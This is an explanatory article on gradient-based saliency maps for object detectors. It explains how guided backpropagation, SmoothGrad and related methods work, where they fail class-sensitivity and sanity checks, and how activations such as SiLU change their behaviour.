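# Gradient-based saliency maps for object detectors: what guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad show

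## Object detectors, saliency maps and gradients

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "dog" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The list doesn't show which pixels produced it. A saliency map is an attempt to show this by giving each pixel in the image a score for its importance to one output of the network. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives, which take little computation (one backward pass through the network) and come directly from the trained weights. How much a saliency map reveals about a detection depends on how the detector turns pixels into boxes and on what a derivative measures.

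### From pixels to boxes

Most detectors begin with a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over its input and produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each filter responded at each position. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the end, the detector produces raw class scores, or logits, which a final function converts into probabilities.

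Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the network's output back towards its input, to compute the derivative of the output with respect to every intermediate value. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the weights, while saliency methods keep the weights fixed and continue the calculation back to the pixels.

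*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes an early and fairly simple detector that illustrates the whole path from image to result. It takes an existing image-classification network, removes the classification layers and uses the rest as a backbone, the part of a detector that turns pixels into feature maps. It then adds layers of decreasing size, so that coarse grids handle large objects and fine grids handle small ones. Each grid cell has four or six anchors, which are preset boxes of different shapes, and an image of 300 by 300 pixels has 8,732 anchors in total. For each anchor, the network outputs a score per class and four offsets, which shift the box's centre and adjust its width and height to fit an object. With 20 classes, that makes more than 200,000 numbers for an image of this size.

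Nearly all of those boxes contain no object, so SSD first discards every box with a confidence below 0.01. Several anchors usually fit the same object, because training rewards high scores for all anchors that overlap it well. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeating with those that remain. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. SSD sets the IoU limit at 0.45 and keeps at most 200 detections.

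Both steps delete candidate boxes without changing the scores of those that remain, so the gradient of a surviving score leaves out the competition between boxes. A pixel may determine which of two overlapping boxes survives but have little effect on that box's score.

SSD is a one-stage detector, meaning that it predicts classes and boxes from feature maps in a single step. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, which has separate subnetworks for classes and boxes and scores about 100,000 anchors per image. *EfficientDet* (2019) uses the same design in a family of models of increasing size. The first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), from 2016, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes directly from each cell. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace how later one-stage detectors, including YOLOv8,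 dropped anchors.

Two-stage detectors propose regions before classifying them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network first runs over the feature map and rates some 20,000 anchor boxes for "objectness", the probability that they contain an object of any class. After non-maximum suppression, the best 300 or so boxes become proposals. The second stage pools the features inside each proposal, assigns a class and refines the box. A pixel can therefore affect the final class score by changing the features inside the proposal or by moving the proposal. Ren and colleagues point out that one of their training schemes ignores the derivative along the second route, because ordinary pooling layers do not supply it. A gradient map computed through such a layer also omits that route.

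Detection transformers do not use anchors or proposals. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that passes the backbone's feature map to a transformer, where every position can use information from every other. A fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, each produce either a class and a box or the label "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, so the network learns to avoid duplicates and needs no step to suppress them.

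All three designs were still in use in 2026, though not equally. Jocher and colleagues call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. That claim deserves some caution because they develop YOLO, but MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs hardware benchmarks, also set up a task force to replace RetinaNet with YOLO11 in its benchmark for edge devices. Most convolutional detectors still rely on non-maximum suppression, though YOLO26 does not. Transformers have become fast enough for real-time use. The model in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) was the first real-time detector to exceed 60 points of average precision on COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs. Two-stage detectors long led in accuracy, but their lead has narrowed considerably, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Research on explaining detectors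 still relies on older models; in their review *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) single out YOLO, SSD, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet.

### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the gradient map to deep image classifiers. They start from a model simple enough to read directly, a linear one:

S(I) = wᵀI + b

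Here I is the image written as a long list of pixel values, S is the class score, and the size of each weight in w indicates how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at I₀:

w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I = I₀

The gradient map is w, the gradient of a target score S with respect to the input pixels, laid out in the shape of the image. For a detector, S is a single number in the output, such as the "dog" logit of one anchor. A detector outputs many such numbers, and choosing among them is a problem in itself.

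Simonyan and colleagues read a large derivative as the mark of a pixel that needs little change to move the score a lot. That is a statement about sensitivity, and it is easy to mistake for a statement about what the pixel contributed, or about what would happen without it. A toy network with two pixels, a and b, and a single ReLU separates the three:

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The output equals the total brightness of the two pixels, up to a maximum of 1. If both pixels have the value 0.8, the output is 1 and a slight change to pixel a doesn't alter it, so the gradient, which measures sensitivity to a, is zero. Setting a to zero lowers the output to 0.8, so the effect of removal is 0.2. Removing both pixels lowers the output from 1 to 0. If their contributions must add up to that drop, each pixel's fair share is 0.5, which differs from both its gradient and the effect of removing it.

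The gradient can also be high for an input whose removal changes nothing. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the gradient for a is 1, its maximum in this function, although a contributes nothing to the output. A real detector contains a vast number of ReLUs, and the linear approximation is exact only as long as none of them switches on or off. Removal is also harder to define in a photograph than in f, where zero means "absent". Painting pixels black removes very little from a photograph of a black cat, and using grey or blurred patches instead is also a matter of choice.

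The displayed map also leaves out some of the information in w. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value. If more red would raise the score by 0.2 per unit and more green would lower it by 0.9, the map shows 0.9. Without the sign, evidence for the dog and evidence against it look alike. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the usual next step, which is to scale the scores from 0 to 1 and overlay them on the photograph in colours from blue to red. If the software stretches each map to fill that scale, the magnitude is lost too, and every map has red patches however weakly the score responds to the image. For example, when a sigmoid, the standard S-shaped squeezing function, converts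 a logit to a class probability of 0.99, the gradient of the probability is about a hundredth of the gradient of the logit at every pixel, but the two stretched maps are identical.

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad start from the same derivative, but guided backpropagation changes the backward rule at the ReLUs, while SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

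These methods are often compared with Grad-CAM, which stops the backward pass at a late layer, averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps, and sums the feature maps, weighted by those averages. The map is only as fine as the layer's grid, so it shows regions but not fine detail.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces D-RISE, a method designed for detectors that uses no gradients. D-RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records each time how closely the best-matching detection still resembles the original in box and class. Each pixel's score is the sum of these resemblances over all the times the pixel was visible.

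### Four readings of a map

Suppose a saliency map for the detection "dog" is bright on the dog's head. A viewer might conclude that the map shows where the dog is, that the dog score is sensitive to those pixels, that the detection depends on them, or that the network classified the object as a dog because of its face. These are different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

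A saliency map can be read as showing where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, so they used the gradient maps of a classifier, trained on image labels alone, to seed a colour segmentation. They drew boxes around the results and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not restricted to image labels. The maps therefore carried information about position, though they needed the segmentation step because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The evidence for this reading comes from comparing maps with outlines that people have drawn. It is the least interesting reading for a detector, which already outputs a box, and it can also mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues found detectors that use ski poles to detect skis, and a tap outside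 the predicted box to detect a sink. A map confined to the sink would match the drawn outline better, but it would describe the detector less accurately because it would leave out the tap.

A plain gradient map shows, by definition, how sensitive the score is to very small changes in a single image. If a method alters the backward rule, the result is no longer the derivative of the score, and its link to the trained network needs to be tested. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. Petsiuk and colleagues ran this test on D-RISE, and the maps became unintelligible, as expected if they depend on the trained weights.

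To test whether a network's output depends on certain pixels, someone has to alter them and run the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of the image and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. A bright patch in a gradient map is at best a prediction of what such an experiment would find. The two-pixel function shows that a map can highlight pixels that matter little and miss pixels that matter.

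Ayyar and colleagues recall a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. A saliency map that highlights the snow is a useful warning, but the same pixels are also white, smooth and close to the edge of the frame, and the map cannot show which of these properties the classifier used. Ayyar and colleagues write that such explanation methods relate inputs to outputs and "do not make causal inferences". A reason for the classifier's decisions is a rule that holds across images, so evidence for it has to come from changing one feature in many images while keeping the rest the same.

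Petsiuk and colleagues planted a known cue by putting a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO images, then trained a YOLOv3 detector on the result. On clean test images, its accuracy for those two classes fell by 11% and 13%, while accuracy for the other classes held steady. When they moved the dot onto plain background, the detector detected a fire hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. In another image, the detector labelled a real hydrant as a bottle, which they attributed to the hydrant's top looking like a bottle top. They tested the dot's role by moving the dot, but they based the bottle explanation only on how a map looked. Testing that explanation would require editing the hydrants in the images.

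## Guided backpropagation and the recovery of the input image

For a photograph of a cat, a classifier's plain gradient map is mostly speckle, while guided backpropagation gives a recognisable cat with some of the background missing. However, in the classifiers that researchers have tested, the change it makes at the ReLUs also means that the map hardly depends on which class it is meant to explain.

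### Three rules at the ReLU

Guided backpropagation grew out of the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. Researchers first proposed DeconvNets in 2011 for learning without labels, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* later used them to examine trained networks. A DeconvNet starts from one active unit in a layer, sets the layer's other units to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse to reconstruct the pattern in the image that activated the unit. At each layer it undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU and filters the result. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so undoing it requires a record, called a "switch", of where each maximum was. Ayyar and colleagues compare this procedure with the gradient calculation and find that the pooling and filtering steps are equivalent but the ReLU step differs.

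Let y be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the layer above on the backward pass. The signal T that continues towards the pixels is:

- gradient map: T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

| Input y | Signal from above R | Gradient map | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
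|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed the combined rule in *Striving for Simplicity* because the DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their classifier, which had no pooling layers and therefore no switches. They reasoned that higher layers respond to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture represents what activates a unit, and a reconstruction has to draw on the particular image. The combined rule does this by using the pattern of active ReLUs from the forward pass. It also blocks negative signals, which removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study.

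To compare the methods, they added max-pooling to the trained network, which provided the switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the DeconvNet failed completely without them. Guided backpropagation also produced cleaner images than the DeconvNet on a second network, which was trained with max-pooling from the start.

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what the higher layers had learned. They judged the pictures by eye and didn't test whether the pictures explain a classification. They also pointed out that neither the DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, so a guided map does not measure sensitivity.

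### What the rule discards

A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two class scores is enough to show the effect on class information:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

A = 3h₁ − h₂, B = h₁ − 3h₂

For the image x = (2, 1), both ReLUs are active and the scores are A = 5 and B = −1. The gradient is (3, −1) for A and (1, −3) for B, so A is most sensitive to the first pixel and B to the second. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal at h₂ in both cases and returns (3, 0) for A and (1, 0) for B. Once the software stretches each map to the same scale, the maps for both classes become (1, 0).

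The guided map for B also omits the pixel with the larger effect. Setting the second pixel to zero would raise B by 3, from −1 to 2, while setting the first to zero would lower B by 2.

Guided backpropagation can even discard pixels that raise the score. The function f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), used earlier to separate sensitivity from contribution, has the value 0.4 when a and b are both 0.2. The gradient is 1 for both pixels, so brightening either one raises the output. But the signal that reaches the ReLU from above is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and returns a map of zeros. The pixels raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it, and guided backpropagation cuts any path of this kind at the first negative signal.

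The final map can still contain negative values because the first layer's filters have both positive and negative weights, and there is no ReLU between those filters and the pixels.

### Why the image comes back

The two-pixel example uses weights chosen to make the maps coincide. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that something similar happens in general, because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

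Their argument begins with a network that has learned nothing. It has an input layer, one convolutional layer with N filters followed by a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class logits. Every weight is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. If the filters are w₁ to w_N and the patches of the image are p₁ to p_J, the logit of class k is

S_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ V_ijk · ReLU(wᵢ · pⱼ)

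where V_ijk is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. At a single patch p, the backward pass adds up the filters that were active there, meaning those with wᵢ · p > 0:

- gradient map: the sum of V_ik · wᵢ over the active filters
- guided backpropagation: the sum of max(V_ik, 0) · wᵢ over the active filters

A filter is active only if its dot product with the patch is positive. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and there are four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two are active, and their sum is (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. With many random filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel in the same way, so the average of the active filters points in the direction of the patch.

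The class weights decide whether this average survives. In guided backpropagation, negative weights become zero, so the remaining weights have a positive average. That average is the same for every class, because all the weights come from the same distribution. The sum is then a copy of the patch, whichever class k is. Placing all the patches back in position gives the theorem: if N is large enough, the guided map of any class approximates the input image, up to scale. (The copies have the direction of each patch but not its length, so some differences in brightness between regions are lost.)

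In the gradient map, the class weights keep their signs and average zero, so copies of the patch with positive and negative weights cancel, leaving only noise. In the example with four filters, class weights of 1 and −1 for the two active filters give (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is unrelated to the patch. This noise is correct for a random network, because the score and its derivative both depend on random weights. The DeconvNet also produces noise in this network, because it blocks the negative class weights but includes the inactive filters, and the average over all the filters is zero.

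Recovering the image takes more filters when the filters are larger. In Nie and colleagues' bound, the number needed is proportional to the number of values in a filter divided by the square of the tolerated error. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels has 27 values, and on the order of a thousand such filters suffice for an error below 0.1. A fully connected unit has a weight for every value in the image, about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so recovery would take an impractical number of units.

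The experiments support this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and the other two methods produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

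The theory extends to max-pooling and to deep networks, which brings it closer to real classifiers. With max-pooling, the DeconvNet also recovers the image, because pooling tends to select active units and so supplies the information about the image that the DeconvNet's own rule ignores. This is consistent with the trouble that Springenberg and colleagues had without switches. The same calculation applies to a deep random network, because the signals that arrive at the first layer are again approximately independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. In a randomly initialized VGG-16, a standard classifier with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet both reproduced the fine details of the photograph.

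### Trained weights and a change of class

The theorem's premises don't hold for trained networks, and the argument about them is less rigorous. The first of Nie and colleagues' two claims about these networks is that learned filters occupy only a small part of the space of possible patches. Patches that activate no filter disappear from the map, so the recovery is partial. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, so smooth regions tend to drop out first, and later layers remove more.

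The second claim is that the guided map is nearly the same for every class. In the trained VGG-16, they compared the weights into two randomly chosen neurons of the first fully connected layer and found nearly identical histograms. From this they infer that all the neurons in this layer have nearly the same guided map. The map for a class is a weighted sum of these maps with no negative weights, so it would also be nearly the same whatever the class. The inference from the histograms is open to doubt, because two sets of weights can have the same histogram and still be arranged very differently. The claim therefore depends on experiments.

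The most direct test is to change only the class. Nie and colleagues gave the trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the highest logit and several randomly chosen ones. The gradient map differed greatly between logits, while the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. They then chose two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for the other two, both in the trained network and in one with random weights.

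This is good evidence that guided maps do not depend on the class, but weaker evidence that gradient maps explain the class. A large distance between maps shows that the map changes with the class, but not that the change is informative, because two fields of independent noise are also far apart, and the gradient maps in the random network are noise.

In another experiment, a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided map hardly changed, so a user relying on the guided map would have seen nearly the same explanation for both answers. This test isolates the effect of the class less cleanly than changing the logit does, because the perturbation also switched some ReLUs on or off.

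Guided maps do depend on training, though. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. The map lost more of the background with each trained convolutional stage they added, but barely changed after the last one, whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. When they instead randomised a single layer of the trained network, the first convolutional layer had the largest effect and blurred the map. A guided map of VGG-16 therefore reflects what the convolutional filters let through, and contains very little information about how the final layers turn it into a class.

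### Other rules that ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in a wider family of methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule. Their theorem concerns the z⁺ rule, which passes importance back in proportion to each input's positive contribution. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one common version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) use this rule.

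Under this rule, the backward pass repeatedly multiplies the signal by matrices with no negative entries, which tends to erase the differences between starting signals. For example, suppose each matrix has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. The starting signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which could stand for two classes, become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one multiplication, and (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) after three. In the limit, the class affects only the overall scale of the map, and this effect disappears when the software normalises the map.

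The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation because its matrices contain negative weights and blocking negative signals makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a different failure and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory, but they include guided backpropagation in their experiments. They replaced the signal at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and compared the resulting signals near the input. For nearly all the modified rules, including guided backpropagation, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The affected methods also produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class. One modified rule, DeepLIFT, avoided the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

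These results hold for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Since ResNet-50 has only a single fully connected layer at the end, class insensitivity is not limited to networks with the large fully connected layers in Nie and colleagues' argument. It is also now a standard criticism of guided backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified rule that fails sanity checks, the best known of which are randomisation tests.

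According to Sixt and colleagues, the criticism of guided backpropagation does not apply to SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, because they use the true gradient. It still applies to smoothed guided backpropagation, which averages maps produced by guided backpropagation's modified rule.

### How far the random-weight theorems reach

The recovery theorem assumes random weights, so it may not apply to a trained network. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give this objection some support in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove a version of the theorem that needs only isotropic weights, meaning weights with no preferred direction, and then show that a trained VGG-16 violates even this milder condition. Its guided maps match the input less closely than those of a random network. In one example, the map keeps the edges of a bird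 but loses the leaves and branches behind it.

The mechanism still operates after training. Zheng and colleagues started with the plain gradient and switched to the guided rule one layer at a time, from the top of the network down. As they converted more layers, the map became more similar to the image in both the trained and random networks. The similarity rose less in the trained network, as expected if learned filters block part of the image.

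They also qualify the claim that guided maps don't depend on the later layers. Replacing the weights of those layers with random numbers leaves the maps nearly unchanged, but deleting most of the weights changes them substantially. The deletion was drastic, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers. It proves that the maps can respond to the later layers, but not that they would respond to the ordinary difference between one trained class and another.

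Nie and colleagues concluded that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues read them more favourably, as a picture of the information that the network uses. To test this, they fed guided maps into a small classifier as if they were photographs. When the classifier responded similarly to a map and to the original photograph, it tended to be right about the photograph. The maps evidently retain something relevant to the decision. But information that the network uses for all its classes can't explain why it preferred one of them, and Zheng and colleagues have no experiment comparable to those with changed logits. Those experiments justify distrust of guided maps for trained classifiers, which the theorem alone would not.

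The evidence for detectors is less direct, since all of these experiments used classifiers. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for explaining detectors, applied guided backpropagation to SSD with a VGG-16 backbone, to Faster R-CNN and to EfficientDet-D0, the smallest EfficientDet. Across its methods, the maps for different objects in an image usually highlighted different regions. This difference need not come from the class, because different objects also have different anchors or proposals. In SSD, the backward pass starts at one grid cell and can only reach the part of the image that feeds into it, so the map moves with the anchor even if the class has no influence. The equivalent of the logit test would be to keep the anchor fixed and change the target score from "dog" to "cat". The results from classifiers suggest that the guided map would hardly change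 in a detector built on ReLUs.

### Detectors without ReLU

One of the toolkit's examples is close to that test. EfficientDet-D0 mistakes a dog for a cat, and Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude from the guided map that the network is "imagining a long tail". A map that barely depends on the class could not explain the choice of "cat", but this one may depend on it, because guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient in this network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) notes that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, which is where the method would block negative signals. The paper gives this as the reason why the method's maps for EfficientDet-D0 are noisy, and the tail is still an interpretation of one of these noisy maps.

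This is now usual for convolutional detectors, many of which have replaced ReLU with the sigmoid linear unit, SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, but it curves smoothly between them, with a minimum of about −0.278, as Ultralytics' *SiLU (Sigmoid Linear Unit)* explains. Ultralytics makes SiLU the default in the convolution block of its YOLO models, as does EasyCV, another vision library.

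Detector designers replace ReLU to improve accuracy. *Simple Training Strategies and Model Scaling for Object Detection* (2021) reports that replacing every ReLU in RetinaNet with SiLU raised average precision from 41.5 to 42.5 and the time per image from 23 to 27 milliseconds. For mobile devices, *PP-PicoDet* (2021) adopted H-Swish, a simpler function with a similar shape, and gained accuracy without losing speed.

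Common software lets users request guided backpropagation for such a network. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, searches the network for ReLU modules and applies the changed rule only to those. If it finds none, it returns the ordinary gradient without an error, and it still issues its usual notice that it is "setting backward hooks on ReLU activations". SignXAI, which works with TensorFlow, likewise changes only the layers whose activation is ReLU.

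A network that does use ReLU can cause the same problem. PyTorch lets programmers write ReLU as either a module or a function call, and according to Captum's documentation, guided backpropagation does not work properly with function calls. A network that mixes the two gets the guided rule at the modules and the plain gradient at the function calls.

The rule would need a new definition for SiLU. The derivative of ReLU is either 0 or 1, so blocking negative signals before or after multiplying by it gives the same result. The derivative of SiLU is negative for inputs below about −1.28. At an input of −2 it is roughly −0.09, so a signal of −1 from above becomes 0 if blocked before multiplying, but 0.09 if multiplied first. The two versions would give different maps, and the recovery theorem would not apply directly to either because it relies on ReLU's sharp division between active and inactive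 filters.

Comparing "guided backpropagation" across SSD, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0 therefore partly means comparing two methods, because the guided rule is absent in EfficientDet-D0. If EfficientDet-D0's maps respond more strongly to a change of class or weights, the detector's design or the missing rule may be responsible. Running the plain gradient on all three detectors would separate the two explanations.

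## SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

The plain gradient depends on the class and the trained weights, but its maps are speckled, and it assigns no importance to a pixel whose effect on the score has levelled off. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients accounts for levelled-off effects by averaging gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both methods use the ordinary backward rule, so they work the same way whether or not a detector contains ReLUs.

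### Why gradient maps are speckled

Small ripples in a function can dominate its slope while barely affecting its value. Take a function of two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

g(a, b) = a + 0.01 · sin(200b)

Pixel a can change the output by 1, and pixel b by at most 0.02. But at b = 0, the gradient is 1 for a and 2 for b, so a gradient map would rank b higher. Brightening b by four of the 255 steps in a digital image, a change hardly anyone would notice, shifts its gradient from 2 to −2.

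Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that something similar happens in image classifiers. A ReLU network's derivatives need not vary smoothly, because they jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off. To show this, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to a person, and recorded the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

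That is one pixel in one photograph, and Smilkov and colleagues did not rule out that the speckle is accurate and scattered pixels really are central to the decision. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect speckle. A function can be written as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and taking the derivative multiplies the size of each oscillation by its frequency. "Frequency" here means how quickly the score goes up and down as a pixel's value changes, not the fineness of detail in the photograph. Fast oscillations that are too small to affect the score can therefore dominate the gradient, as the ripple in g does.

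### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ)

Here M is the gradient map, and each εᵢ is an image of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, though they found that the best level depends on the image. More samples give a smoother map, but they saw little change beyond 50. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

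They chose these settings by eye, arguing that no correct map exists to compare with. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, with the greatest improvement for objects on a uniform background. They also took photographs containing objects of two classes, such as a cat and a dog, and subtracted one class's map from the other's. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the two objects best and guided backpropagation worst, but they did not know why. Nie and colleagues' theory, published a year later, offers an explanation.

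Gaussian noise has no upper or lower limit, so it pushes some pixels outside the valid range. For example, about half the noisy values of a black pixel are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add extra noise to the saliency map, and estimates that they make up as much as 12.6% of all values.

### The gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation if the maps keep their signs. Define a blurred version of the function f as its average output over noisy copies of the input:

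f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Shifting x shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of samples grows. The corners of the ReLUs don't affect this, because f is continuous there and random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner. SmoothGrad blurs the function, not the photograph. Two images that differ slightly share most of their noisy copies, so f_σ changes more smoothly between them than f does.

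For a single ReLU and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gradient of a noisy copy is 1 if x + ε is positive and 0 otherwise. SmoothGrad is therefore the probability that x + ε is positive:

| x | ReLU(x) | Gradient | Blurred ReLU | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

At x = −0.1, the ReLU's gradient is 0, but SmoothGrad gives 0.31 because the noise makes the input positive in 31% of the copies. That value is the correct gradient of the ReLU averaged over the noise.

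In the function g, blurring leaves the gradient for a at 1 but shrinks the gradient for b from 2 to 0.27 with σ = 0.01, and to less than 0.001 with σ = 0.02. The ranking of the two pixels therefore depends on the noise level. The noise corrects a misleading ranking here, but only because we know the ripple is unimportant. In a real network, a similar ripple might be a fine distinction that the network uses.

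SmoothGrad also does little to reveal effects that have levelled off, unless the noise is large enough to reach inputs where the gradient is nonzero. The earlier function f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) has zero gradient when both pixels are 0.8, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives each pixel a saliency of only about 0.02.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, show that SmoothGrad's map can be computed without gradients. For each pixel, SmoothGrad's expected value equals the covariance between the pixel's noisy value and the network's output, divided by σ². These values are also the weights of the linear function that best fits the network's outputs on the noisy copies, which makes SmoothGrad equivalent to a simple version of LIME, a method that explains a network by fitting an easily readable model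 around one input. They also prove that small changes to the image can change the expected map only slightly, and that this guarantee weakens as σ decreases. *GLIME* (2023) points out that the map approaches the plain gradient as σ approaches zero.

### Absolute values and guided maps

The blurred-function interpretation fails if software takes absolute values before averaging. In g with σ = 0.02, the gradient for b varies between −2 and 2 across copies. The signed values cancel almost completely, but their absolute values average 1.27, so b still ranks above a. Such a map shows the function's average steepness near the image, regardless of sign. Taking the absolute value after averaging also loses the sign, but the map still shows the magnitude of the blurred function's gradient.

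*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) applies SmoothGrad to RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, using 20 noisy copies of the image at a noise level of 0.05 and matching boxes between copies by their overlap. The paper describes averaging maps of absolute gradient values, with the largest value taken over the three colour channels. By that description, the resulting maps are not gradients of a blurred detector.

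SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, so positive and negative values can cancel. For example, the function |x| has a gradient of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so SmoothGrad gives 0 at x = 0, although any change to x raises the output. To avoid this cancellation, Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend averaging squared gradients. But squaring also preserves ripples, so in g it gives 1 for a and about 2 for b. They also prove that the squared version can give contradictory results when the noise level changes, and they propose a rule for choosing the level so that users don't pick the map they expected to see.

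Smoothed guided backpropagation averages maps that are not gradients of f. A plain gradient depends only on the function a network computes, and so does an average of plain gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this property implementation invariance and lists SmoothGrad among the methods that have it. Guided backpropagation lacks this property. With both pixels at 0.2, it returns zeros for 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), as before, but ones for a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1), although the two functions have the same output for every input. Averaging over noisy copies gives the same two maps, because guided backpropagation blocks the same signals in every copy.

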